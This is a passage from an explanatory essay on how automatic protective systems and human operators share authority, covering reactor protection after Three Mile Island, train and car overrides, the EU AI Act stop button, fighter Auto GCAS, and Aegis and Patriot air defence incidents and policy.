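Without this rule, a reading that briefly dipped back below its limit could stop the sequence halfway, with some valves open and others shut. But some actions have to end eventually, since a pump that never stops will overfill whatever it is filling. According to *Automatic Termination of a Protective Action* (Heil, 1986), engineers voting on the 1980 edition asked whether a system could end its own action automatically, and the committee revised the text to clarify this. The clause also allows operators to intervene deliberately.

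Starting a protective action is much easier than stopping one. IEEE 603 requires manual controls for every protective action that the system starts automatically. Operators at the Salem plant in New Jersey needed these controls twice in February 1983. According to the NRC's *Issue 75*, poor maintenance caused both breakers that should have tripped the reactor to fail to open, and operators shut it down by hand each time. If the automatic and manual trips fail independently, with probabilities *a* and *m*, the reactor keeps running with probability *am*.

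This arrangement causes more unnecessary shutdowns, but they cost far less than an accident. A 1,000-megawatt plant that loses a day's output at $50 per megawatt-hour loses $1.2 million, while the cleanup at Three Mile Island cost about $1 billion. By the threshold formula *C*/(*C* + *L*), shutting down is worthwhile if the chance of such an accident is above roughly 0.12%, even counting only money.

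### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania. Pressure in the reactor rose, a relief valve opened, and the reactor shut down automatically, as designed. The valve should then have closed but stuck open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. A light in the control room showed only that the electric power holding the valve open had gone off, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed.

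About two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps automatically began injecting water. The operators were watching the water level in the pressurizer, a tank that normally holds a cushion of steam to keep the pressure steady. The level was rising because steam forming elsewhere in the system was pushing water into the tank. They concluded that the reactor had too much water, but it was actually losing water through the valve.

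The *Report Of The President's Commission* on the accident at Three Mile Island found that the operators cut the injection of cooling water from 1,000 gallons per minute to less than 100. The system lost some 32,000 gallons in the first 100 minutes, an average of 320 a minute, which was about a third of the full flow but more than three times the reduced flow. Much of the core was uncovered for long periods and suffered severe damage. The commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage, even with the relief valve open, if the operators had left the injection alone.

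The accident shows why a protective action should run to completion, but it also shows the limits of a written rule. IEEE 279 had required completion since 1971. The rule could ensure that the pumps started and did not stop by themselves, but the operators could still turn them down and believed they had a good reason to.

Completely removing the operators' power to stop the injection pumps would also have been risky. A pressurizer full of water has no steam cushion, so small changes in temperature can cause large swings in pressure. The operators' training had made them afraid of this, but they had no reliable test for when injection was no longer needed. In April 1979, the NRC told plants of this design to keep injecting until, among other conditions, the coolant was at least 50°F below its boiling point. Operators could still stop the pumps, but the decision now depended on a measurement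 that would have revealed the problem at Three Mile Island.

### Breaking the license in an emergency

A reactor's license contains technical specifications, which set operating limits and list the equipment that must be working. These specifications cannot cover every emergency. US regulation 10 CFR 50.54(x) therefore lets a plant take reasonable action that departs from its license when the action is "immediately needed to protect the public health and safety" and no permitted action that would give adequate or equivalent protection is immediately apparent.

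Paragraph (y) requires approval before the action "as a minimum, by a licensed senior operator". The NRC's *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* says this is the lowest rank that may approve it. Part 53, a newer set of licensing rules in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), repeats the two conditions but also accepts approval from a "generally licensed reactor operator".

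The regulation lets people at the plant override a standing order from people who are absent, in line with Billings's principle. It keeps the decision within the chain of command but requires only someone who is already there. Waiting for officials in Washington could take longer than the emergency allows.

However, seniority is a weak safeguard against a shared misunderstanding. At Three Mile Island, the plant's managers and engineers also struggled to work out what was happening. A senior operator who believed the reactor was overfilling could have approved the wrong action in good faith.

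### How a train brakes against its driver

Trains need long distances to stop. A train traveling at speed *v* that brakes at a steady rate *a* needs

*d* = *v*²/(2*a*)

A train braking at 0.7 m/s² from 160 km/h takes about 1.4 kilometers to stop, often farther than the driver can see. A driver who notices a red signal late may be unable to stop in time.

The European Train Control System (ETCS) permits each train to run as far as a certain point, called the end of authority. A computer on the train keeps calculating whether the train can still stop there. If the driver brakes too late, the computer gives a warning and then applies the brakes, and the driver cannot cancel them while the train is still going too fast. If the train passes the point anyway, the computer stops it with the emergency brake.

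Sometimes a train has to go farther although the system has given it no permission, for example because equipment beside the track has failed. The European Railway Agency's *Authorising the passing of an EOA (OVR)*, part of its handbook for drivers, sets out how:

1. The signaller, who controls traffic on the line, gives the driver a formal order called European Instruction 1, with any restrictions on the movement.
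2. The driver checks the speed limit.
3. The driver selects the override function and moves off within a set speed.

The override function ends after a set time or distance, or as soon as the train has passed the old stopping point or received a new permission to proceed. The train then usually continues in "staff responsible" mode, which still limits its speed and distance.

The handbook states, "The driver shall not use the Override procedure unless authorised by signaller". However, the override button works if the train's speed is low enough, its operating mode is suitable and its data is valid, whether or not the signaller has given permission. The computer enforces the stopping point, but the system depends on the driver to ask permission before overriding it.

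A driver who skipped the call could get the train moving, but would commit what EU rules call an "end of authority passed without permission". A 2025 regulation defines this to include any train that goes beyond its permitted point in this way, even if nothing happens afterward.

According to the handbook, a driver using the override is "fully responsible for the train driving". The limit to "the train driving" matters because the driver can control the speed and watch the track, but often cannot know whether another train is standing around the next curve. That information comes from the signaller, so making the driver responsible for the whole decision would break the rule that responsibility should not exceed ability. Unlike the controller at Überlingen, a signaller dealing with a stopped train has time to find out what is on the line.

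### What a car driver may override

The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, written for cars without automation, required that "every driver shall at all times be able to control his vehicle". According to GlobalAutoRegs' *1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic* (2013), this wording raised doubts about whether modern driver assistance was compatible with the convention. In January 2014, Austria, Belgium, France, Germany and Italy proposed an amendment in *Consistency between the Convention on Road Traffic (1968) and Vehicle Technical Regulations*.

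Under the amendment, which took effect in March 2016, a system that influences driving is acceptable if it meets the international technical regulations for vehicles or if it "can be overridden or switched off by the driver". The Convention itself therefore does not require a driver override for systems that meet the regulations. Since July 2022, a further article has allowed an automated driving system to satisfy the requirement that a vehicle have a driver, provided the system complies with technical and national rules.

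UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 152* (2020), which covers automatic emergency braking in passenger cars and vans, leaves final authority with the driver. It requires that the driver be able to interrupt both the collision warning and the braking through an action that shows awareness of the danger. This can include pressing the accelerator to the floor or using the turn signal.

The weakness of this rule is that the software has to infer the driver's awareness from a movement. A driver who panics and hits the accelerator by mistake makes the same movement as one who sees a truck coming up from behind and accelerates to get out of its way.

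Switching automatic braking off, unlike interrupting it once, also removes protection against later dangers. Some cars disable it when the driver turns off stability control, for example to get moving in snow. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152* (2026) describes a proposal to require at least two deliberate actions in such cases. This would make it harder to disable automatic braking by accident while still leaving drivers the choice.

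### Why a safe state changes the rules

The three fields differ in what happens if the machine simply stops things, and in who gets hurt if somebody overrules it wrongly.

| | Reactor | Train | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe state | Shut down, as long as cooling continues | Stopped, in most places | Stopped, but not in fast traffic |
| Time to ask someone | Often minutes | As long as necessary once stopped | Usually none |
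| People at risk | Staff and the public nearby | Driver, passengers and people on other trains | Driver, passengers and other road users |
| Who may overrule the machine or the written limit | Operators; a senior operator must approve breaking the license | Driver, on the signaller's order | Driver alone |

A safe state makes it cheap to ask for a second opinion. Suppose a wrong override costs *L*, and asking someone reduces the chance of one from *e*₁ to *e*₂. If waiting for the answer costs *D*, asking is worthwhile when

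*D* < (*e*₁ − *e*₂)*L*

In an example with invented numbers, a collision costs $10 million and asking the signaller reduces the chance of a wrong decision from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, so asking is worth up to $9,000. Holding a train for a few minutes will often cost less than that. For a car about to crash, *D* is the crash itself, so no plausible improvement in judgment could justify waiting.

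Stopping or shutting down is not always safe. A burning train should usually leave a tunnel before it stops, and stopping a car on a railway crossing is more dangerous than driving on. A reactor that has been shut down can still melt if it has no cooling. Designers therefore have to define the safe state for each situation, including what must keep running.

The other difference is who is at risk, which affects how much weight the operator's wishes deserve. Someone who endangers only themselves has a good claim to decide how much risk to take. People living near a reactor and passengers on an oncoming train have not agreed to rely on one operator's judgment, which supports requiring a second person's approval. Yet car drivers, who also endanger strangers, have the most freedom of the three. Risk to others cannot explain that freedom, but lack of time can, as can the lack of a signaller or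 senior operator to call. Three cases are too few to separate these causes, and the rules for nuclear weapons, which endanger far more outsiders, are different again.

### The stop button in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets a single duty of human oversight for many kinds of "high-risk" systems, including software for hiring and credit scoring. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that overseers be able to "disregard, override or reverse" a system's output, and to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or something similar so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state". Providers must enable this "as appropriate and proportionate" and help overseers stay aware of automation bias.

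For remote biometric identification, the Article also forbids acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Law enforcement and border control can be exempt where the law treats this requirement as disproportionate. The Article governs when people can override AI but contains no test for the reverse.

The duty was due to start on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed it in July because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) moves the start to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices and elevators. Systems on the market before these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but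 those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

Cars and trains largely fall outside the duty even then. *Annex I* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) lists their safety laws in Section B, to which Article 14 does not apply directly. For AI safety components in vehicles, Mishcon de Reya's *Article 109 Amendment to Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* quotes a weaker obligation, that the Act's requirements "shall be taken into account" when the Commission writes certain detailed rules. The 2026 regulation moved machinery into Section B as well, but required the Commission to add matching requirements to the machinery rules.

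A stop button suits a hiring program, which does no harm while it is off. It is harder to reconcile with the principle behind IEEE 603 that a protective action, once started, should finish. At Three Mile Island, stopping emergency cooling partway damaged the core. Article 14 of the EU AI Act refers to a safe state, which allows for systems that must keep running, if designers read it carefully. When a system protects people by running, the stop button should transfer the job to a backup or a trained person before it turns anything off.

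## Automatic ground collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

A fighter diving at the ground can't stop safely, and its pilot may be unconscious. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control at the last moment, pulls the aircraft clear of the ground and returns control to the pilot. Operational F-16s have carried it since 2014. Fighter pilots guard their authority closely, but most of the test pilots who worked on Auto GCAS accepted a system that takes control before notifying them.

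### Why warnings were not enough

Controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, accounts for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024). A hard turn can drain blood from the brain until the pilot passes out, and in cloud or darkness a pilot can lose track of which way is up. Lockheed Martin, one of the system's developers, also lists mental overload and fixation on a target as causes on its *Auto GCAS* page.

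In *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, Niedober, Ho and colleagues explain why the ground warnings fighters already had fell short. Pilots switched the warnings off because so many were needless. An unconscious or disoriented pilot could not respond to them, and even an alert pilot might misread them or fly the wrong escape maneuver.

In 2003, the US Secretary of Defense ordered the armed services to halve accidents. A Pentagon study in 2005 and 2006 found that the rate of ground collisions had not changed despite numerous warning systems, and that fighters could meet the goal only with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS).

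Engineers had been working on the idea since 1984. NLR, the Dutch aerospace research center, attributes part of the delay to early computers, which could not store enough data. It adds that the prospect of saving money on lost aircraft finally convinced the Pentagon.

### How Auto GCAS decides

The system repeats the same steps throughout the flight:

1. It locates the aircraft on a digital map of the terrain.
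2. It projects the aircraft's path ahead.
3. It extracts a profile of the nearby terrain from the map, based on the aircraft's position and current maneuver.
4. It compares the path with the profile.
5. If a collision is imminent, it rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g and returns control once the aircraft is clear.

The aircraft has to roll upright before it pulls up, because pulling back while inverted steers it toward the ground. The captain of China Airlines 006 pulled back hard without knowing which way up he was.

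The software models the 5 g recovery to find the last moment it can safely begin. An aircraft diving at 30 degrees and 400 knots loses about 470 feet after its wings are level, according to the pull-up formula used earlier for airliners. The software adds a margin for errors in the map, the sensors and the model.

### The 1.5-second limit

A recovery that starts too early interrupts a pilot who has the situation under control. The developers ran flight tests in 1997, with Swedish participation, to find out how early was too early. Pilots flew toward terrain under different conditions and pulled up at the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended.

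Pilots wanted the recovery to be aggressive and to start late. They would accept it starting no more than about 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which a hard pull-up would still miss the ground.

Earlier designers measured this tolerance as a height, but time works better across different kinds of flying. At 400 knots, an aircraft descends about 500 feet in 1.5 seconds in a 30-degree dive, but only about 90 feet in a 5-degree dive. A fixed 500-foot margin would keep interrupting low-level flights, and a 90-foot margin would be too small in a steep dive.

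The result also counts against warnings. Even a pilot who is aware of the situation needs at least two seconds to consistently begin a proper recovery, so a useful warning must come at least half a second before pilots consider it justified. Niedober and colleagues conclude that every ground warning system will produce some nuisance alerts, and that the machine has to fly the recovery itself. A warning is more intrusive than automatic recovery for fighter pilots because it has to come earlier, whereas in the driver models it was the less intrusive choice.

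### The design rules and the pilot's override

The developers ranked three rules: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. MCAS would have failed the first rule. It makes sense to rank collision avoidance last, even though it is the system's purpose, because an F-16 with an inactive Auto GCAS is no more dangerous than one without it, whereas a false intervention could cause a crash or spoil an attack. In the threshold formula, the designers treated *C*, the harm from a false intervention, as very high. They also made the system wait until the last moment, so the probability of danger was high when it acted.

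Because pilots insisted on final authority, the test team at first let them override the automatic recovery at any time. Then a 0.3-second override made the aircraft lose hundreds of extra feet of altitude, according to Mark Skoog, a NASA engineer quoted by NLR. The team concluded that giving pilots full authority over the autopilot would weaken the protection.

In the design Skoog describes, the pilot cannot roll or yaw the aircraft during a recovery but can pull harder, up to the angle-of-attack limit. The pilot can also cancel the recovery by pressing a paddle switch at the base of the stick or pushing the stick with 19 pounds of force.

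So pilots could no longer modify most of the maneuver, but they could still stop it. A confused pilot's small stick movements are likely to be wrong, while a pilot who reaches for a switch is more likely to be acting deliberately. This fits Billings's exception for automation that the operator can easily countermand. The remaining danger is that a disoriented pilot who is convinced the machine is wrong can still cancel the recovery.

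### The record in service

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Pilots outnumber aircraft because one of the F-16s had two seats. According to Asia Times, the Air Force Safety Center can take up to three months to review a possible save.

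In 2016, a foreign student training in Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn. His instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. Auto GCAS had already begun to recover the aircraft when the student came to and pulled harder, the only change to the maneuver that the designers had left to the pilot. AOPA's *Automation saves another pilot* reports that he later told NASA engineers he thought he was waking up in bed and that what he saw "doesn't really make sense".

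The published totals include only successes, so nobody can use them to calculate how often Auto GCAS pulls up needlessly or fails to prevent a crash. Its developers designed it to prevent up to 98% of past accidents of this kind, leaving at least 2% that it could not prevent. It also relies on GPS and its terrain map, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology*, so an error in either could make it respond wrongly.

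The system sometimes makes needless recoveries. In *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024) write that "some nuisance is expected" in military use because of technical limits and the demands of combat. Their project team included people who had tested the system on the F-16 and F-35.

The Air Force began using Auto GCAS on the F-35 in 2019, and the Navy is now following. The technology "could have prevented multiple fatal F/A-18 mishaps over the past two decades", according to Navy budget documents quoted in Aviation Week's *Boeing F/A-18 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Makes Strides* (2025). Test squadrons flew 177 test points with a related system for older F/A-18s, including flights over desert and mountains to check for false activations. In September 2026, Aviation Week reported that the newer Super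 Hornets and Growlers will also get Auto GCAS.

### Why pilots accepted it

The automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) faced early opposition, including from fighter pilots, Skoog recalls in Space Daily's *NASA-Supported Collision Avoidance System Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot In Fourth Confirmed Rescue*. Koltai, Ho and colleagues found in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust* that some people in the Air Force believed crashes into the ground weeded out weak pilots. Supporters therefore promoted Auto GCAS as a way to improve combat ability as well as safety.

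Koltai and colleagues asked 15 experimental test pilots, all of whom had flown with Auto GCAS, to name the highest level on Sheridan and Verplank's scale that they would be comfortable with in that system. Of these pilots, 64% chose level 7, at which the computer acts and then always informs the person. Niedober and colleagues asked 15 engineers the same question, and 80% chose level 7. They also interviewed 12 of the engineers.

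In groups this small, one answer changes the result by about seven percentage points. The participants had also helped develop or test the system, and Koltai and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made them more favorable toward it. The pilots with the least exposure to Auto GCAS chose the lowest levels. Experience may have made the others more favorable, but people who liked the system may also have stayed with it longer. Both studies took place before ordinary F-16 squadrons had the system, so they provide little evidence about the pilots who now fly with it.

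Interviews with test pilots in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) suggest that the absence of false alarms mattered most to them. The pilots also valued the system's reliability and its recovery maneuver, which matched their own training. Two chevrons on the head-up display move toward each other as the aircraft nears the ground and meet when the recovery begins, so the recovery does not surprise the pilot.

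Some pilots thought the chevrons would help them pull up before the machine did, while others feared that pilots would use them to judge how low they could fly. Three of the 15 expected the system to change how people fly, and one said he had flown lower more comfortably because of it. If Auto GCAS really stops 98% of these accidents, pilots would have to get into such danger 50 times as often to cancel out the benefit. A smaller increase would still reduce the benefit, especially if pilots took risks that the system was not designed to handle.

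Many pilots also recommended the system for their colleagues without mentioning that it might save their own lives. People more readily accept a machine that will overrule others than one that will overrule them.

Pilots accept Auto GCAS partly because its only aim is to keep the aircraft from hitting the ground. Inagaki and Sheridan expected people to resist automation that opposes their intentions, but Auto GCAS rarely does this, since almost no pilot wants to hit the ground. Ground warnings had the same aim, yet pilots switched them off. The difference was timing, because Auto GCAS acts only when a pilot would normally have pulled up already.

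The narrow aim made that timing possible because mountains do not move and the developers could measure when skilled pilots would act. They could not have run a similar test for a weapon that acts on other people, because the operator's comfort does not reflect those people's interests.

### Light aircraft and airliners

Civil aircraft must pull up earlier than fighters because certified autopilots generally stay below 2 g. At the same speed and dive angle, a 2 g pull-up loses four times as much height as a 5 g one. The pilot is less likely to agree that a recovery is necessary when it starts earlier. LeClair and colleagues found a partial solution in 53 test flights with a light aircraft. Software that checks several escape routes, including turns, can wait longer before it intervenes, even with a gentler maneuver. Their system avoided the terrain in re-creations of real accidents, but the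 tests also revealed critical deficiencies in the software.

They keep the three military rules and require a way for the pilot to disconnect the system at once. Citing the 737 MAX, they argue that a developer must count the collisions a safety system causes as well as those it prevents. They propose measuring the balance with a risk ratio:

*R* = (*N* + *U* + *I*) / *W*

*W* is the number of collisions that would happen without the system. *N* is the number the system was never designed to prevent, *U* is the number it tries and fails to prevent, and *I* is the number it causes. If *W* is 100 and *N*, *U* and *I* are 20, 10 and 5, then *R* is (20 + 10 + 5) / 100, or 0.35. An *R* below 1 means there are fewer collisions with the system than without it.

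LeClair and colleagues would allow one erroneous activation that creates a risk of collision per 100,000 flight hours en route, and ten times as many near airports. US general aviation has about one fatal accident, from any cause, per 100,000 hours. The proposal therefore depends on pilots recognizing and canceling nearly all dangerous errors. LeClair and colleagues expect pilots to do so in clear daylight, but in cloud a pilot would have to check other instruments before deciding whether the system was wrong.

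Another emergency system, Garmin Autoland, can land an aircraft whose pilot is incapacitated. *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports only one recorded activation in a real emergency. That activation succeeded, but one case is far too few to estimate how often the system would fail.

Honeywell engineer Don Bateman described a similar idea for airliners in 2007. According to AeroSafety World (2008), Bateman had seen crews take as long as 30 seconds to respond to a warning. Honeywell flew a modified Airbus A319 toward a mountain in California three times while the test pilot ignored the alerts, and the automatic recovery worked. The planned system would wait at least six seconds after the "pull up" warning, so that it would act only when the crew had clearly failed to respond.

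Bateman wanted fewer than one unwanted activation per million flights. Crews would have a switch to disable the system at first, and manufacturers would remove the switch after millions of trouble-free flights. That may be too soon, because a system that completes *n* flights without a false activation could still have a true rate as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Showing that the system met Bateman's target would take three million flights without a false activation, and even those might not expose a very rare fault like the one on Qantas 72, which appeared once in 28 million flight hours.

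## Air defence weapons and the commander's authority

An automatic air defense system fires at other people, and a commander is responsible for the result, unlike Auto GCAS, which overrides a pilot to save that pilot's life. The US Navy's Aegis ships and the US Army's Patriot batteries have been able to fire without a person's approval since the 1980s. In 1988, the crew of an Aegis cruiser killed 290 people after misreading correct data. In 2003, Patriot units killed three allied airmen after the computers misidentified their aircraft.

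### Modes that a commander selects beforehand

A ship's radar mounted 15 meters above the sea can first detect a missile flying at 5 meters when it is about 25 kilometers away. At 300 meters per second, the missile arrives in less than 90 seconds; at 850 meters per second, it arrives in about 30 seconds. A crew might handle one such missile but not a dozen. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, explains that the Aegis and Patriot systems have automatic modes for raids that would overwhelm human operators.

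Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes the Aegis controls in *Army of None* (2018). Before any threat appears, officers write rules called doctrine statements, which define a threat by features such as its speed, altitude and heading. The captain chooses which rules to activate and what the computer may do when a target matches one. In most modes, a person must still act before the ship fires a missile, but in Auto-Special mode it fires unless someone stops it. The crew can veto the engagement, deactivate the rule or use a master switch that blocks every launch.

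Patriot crews have a similar choice of modes. In semiautomatic mode, the computer classifies a target and the operator gives the order to fire. In automatic mode, the computer fires unless the operator intervenes. An order to hold fire also requires the crew to destroy any interceptor already in flight.

Switching either system to automatic mode moves it from about level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the computer acts only with human approval, to level 6, where it acts unless a human stops it. The commander keeps final authority but exercises most of it in advance. According to CNAS, both systems can return to human control quickly, which matters most when friendly aircraft are nearby.

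### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On March 23, 2003, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The UK Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The criteria were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado met them as it descended to land. The aircraft did not answer the battery's electronic identification request, probably because its transponder had lost power.

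The crew had about a minute to decide. They had trained on generic threats, with little attention to false alarms or to the weapons Iraq actually had. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they lacked the wider picture of the airspace. The inquiry thought that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. If the missile had been real, though, the crew could have died waiting.

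Ten days later, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. This time the computer had reported a ballistic missile. According to Scharre, the officer in charge had only ordered crews to ready their launchers, but one battery was in automatic mode and fired as soon as its launchers were ready.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's record in 2005. During the war, Patriot had engaged nine ballistic missiles and shot down two coalition aircraft, so friendly aircraft made up 18% of the 11 targets it engaged. Coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, so a system that wrongly fired on only one flight in 20,000 would still shoot down about two. The board found that Patriot operated largely automatically and that operators had learned to trust the software. It recommended giving operators more control.

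A machine veto, in which the computer refuses the crew's order to fire, would not have saved the Tornado if it relied on the same classification, because the computer had made the original mistake. The veto would have needed information about which missiles Iraq had, where friendly aircraft were due to fly and what other radars were detecting. The coalition had such information, but the battery did not. A second check that independently catches nine errors in ten reduces the rate of wrong engagements from 1 in 20,000 flights to 1 in 200,000, but a check that uses the same faulty data may not reduce it at all.

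### USS Vincennes

On July 3, 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. About seven minutes later, the ship shot down the airliner, killing all 290 people aboard.

The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's recollections with the ship's recorded data. The recordings showed an aircraft climbing through about 12,000 feet at 380 knots and transmitting a civilian code, but the crew believed an F-14 fighter was descending toward them and gaining speed. An operator had briefly picked up a military code, probably from a different aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, and others had accepted the identification. One officer warned the captain that the aircraft might be commercial. Fogarty concluded that stress and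 expectation may have led crew members to distort the data without realizing it.

The ship's large screens did not show altitude, so operators had to compare successive numbers on a small readout to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. Fogarty recommended changing the displays. CNAS blames the shootdown on overloaded commanders and argues that better automation for combining data might have prevented it. This is plausible because the computer had the correct altitude throughout.

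A computer with a veto on the Vincennes would therefore have needed less new information than one at the Patriot battery, but it would still have had to interpret the information it had. Because a climbing aircraft can be hostile, the computer would have had to combine the climb with the civilian code, the nearby airway and the airline timetable, even though the flight had left 27 minutes late, and to discount the stray military code.

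Under the threshold formula, blocking the shot is worthwhile if the probability that the aircraft is an airliner exceeds *C*/(*C* + *L*), where *L* is the loss from shooting down an airliner and *C* is the loss from sparing a real attacker. An Iraqi missile attack on the frigate USS Stark a year earlier, which killed 37 sailors, gives a rough value for *C*. If *C* is 37 lives and *L* is 290, the threshold is about 11%.

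Few captains would accept a computer that could refuse to defend the ship on an 11% chance. A soft protection would have been easier to accept. The computer could have announced that the target was climbing and required the captain to confirm the order again. This would have taken a few seconds of the three minutes and 40 seconds between the captain learning of the possible threat and the decision to fire.

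### Strangers at risk and an enemy who deceives

A needless pull-up by Auto GCAS endangers its own pilot, but an air defense system that fires needlessly kills strangers who had no say in how it works. Unlike Auto GCAS, which guards against terrain, an air defense system also faces an enemy that tries to deceive it. Suppose a ship's computer refuses to fire at aircraft climbing along an airway at less than 400 knots. In peacetime, nearly all such aircraft are airliners, but an enemy that learns the rule can fly the same way. The ship then loses some of its protection, and airliners are in more danger because ships' crews no longer trust that flight profile. International law forbids attacking under a civilian disguise, but a captain cannot count on the enemy to obey. The computer's veto may therefore fail in war even if it performed perfectly in testing.

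An air defence weapon has no safe state that protects everyone. Holding fire is safe for the aircraft overhead, but it may allow an attack to sink the ship.

### Directive 3000.09

US policy on these weapons is in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012, and the Pentagon last updated it in January 2023. It classifies weapons by what the human operator selects:

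| Category | What the person decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | The target or specific group of targets | A bomb that releases 40 submunitions over a chosen group of armored vehicles |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | When to activate the weapon and whether to stop it | Aegis or Patriot in automatic mode |
| Autonomous without supervision | When and where to activate it | CAPTOR, a Cold War mine that launched a torpedo at passing submarines |

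The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires all such systems to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase has no agreed definition. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) reports that US diplomats said in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level of judgment depends on the circumstances. The directive does not require a human in or on the loop. Other governments want stricter wording. The Cove, an Australian Army website, reports that 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in September 2025.

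The directive relies on senior officials, rather than a fixed rule, to review a weapon before development and again before fielding (Wood and Hamilton, 2026, *Winning by the Rules*). Lawyers separately review whether the military could use it lawfully. According to Breaking Defense, the 2023 revision added a flowchart of go/no-go decisions and a working group to manage the process, but no major new limits. The directive exempts supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks, so Aegis and Patriot do not need senior approval for their traditional role.

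The Pentagon has sometimes been stricter than the directive now requires. Before the directive existed, the US military developed LOCAAS, a small flying weapon that could search 62 square miles for missile launchers. It passed its tests, but CNAS reports that Pentagon leaders never fielded it because they feared it would hit the wrong targets, especially over larger areas or longer searches. The directive requires such a weapon to finish within the time its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask for further instructions.

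The policy is now under revision. On June 5, 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, by September 3, and yearly reviews after that. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned in a letter to the defense secretary that a rapid rewrite might shorten testing or limit human judgment. The Office of Senator Gallego lists friendly fire among his questions. On September 23, Wood and Hamilton still used the existing review as their main example, and no new text seems to have become public by early December.

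The Pentagon is creating an Autonomous Warfare Command, which should begin operating by October 1, 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command is meant to expand the use of uncrewed systems quickly, which will probably increase pressure on the review process.

### How responsibility reaches the commander

Command responsibility is the legal doctrine that makes commanders liable for subordinates' crimes that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. It fits autonomous weapons poorly, because a machine is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime. The White House memorandum defines the chain of command as a "succession of individuals", which also excludes machines.

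Releasing an autonomous weapon is a decision to attack, so the law can hold the commander directly responsible for it. The commander must have good reason to expect that the weapon will distinguish lawful targets from civilians and that any civilian harm will not be excessive. Courts ask what a reasonable commander would have decided with the information available at the time. The US directive on autonomy in weapon systems requires everyone who authorizes, directs or operates such a weapon to take appropriate care and comply with the law of war (Garamone, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*). Command responsibility in the narrower sense applies to superiors who knew that a unit was using the weapon unlawfully and did nothing.

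A commander can be responsible only for what was reasonably foreseeable, and events are harder to foresee the further ahead they are. Just Security gives the example of a drone swarm that a brigade launches at a formation of tanks spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. The commander approved an attack on the formation, but it is unclear whether that approval covers hunting for individual tanks, or who is responsible if the swarm's attacks are then unlawful.

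Simple geometry shows why this matters. A tank that moves at speed *v* for time *t* can be anywhere in an area of up to

*A* = π(*vt*)²

Something moving at 20 kilometers per hour could be anywhere within an area of about 140 square kilometers after 20 minutes. Doubling the delay quadruples the area, so the commander knows less about which civilians are inside it.

*AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) argues that existing law cannot handle autonomous weapons because it governs human decisions. One of its examples is a swarm of ten drones that killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut, Ukraine, about two years earlier. The manufacturer said of the selected area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". Someone who launches a weapon knowing this has made a decision that a court can judge, so the example is weaker support than it first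 appears. The gap in the law is wider when a weapon does something that nobody involved could have predicted.

### Can people still intervene in time?

The management professor Michael Santoro argues in an essay for the Modern War Institute, a research center at West Point, that last-minute human override is "structurally fragile" in combat. He thinks commanders and political leaders should decide beforehand how to balance missed threats against innocent deaths and build that balance into the system. Otherwise, the decision is left to a frightened soldier who, for example, sees a white van after intelligence has linked one to a threat.

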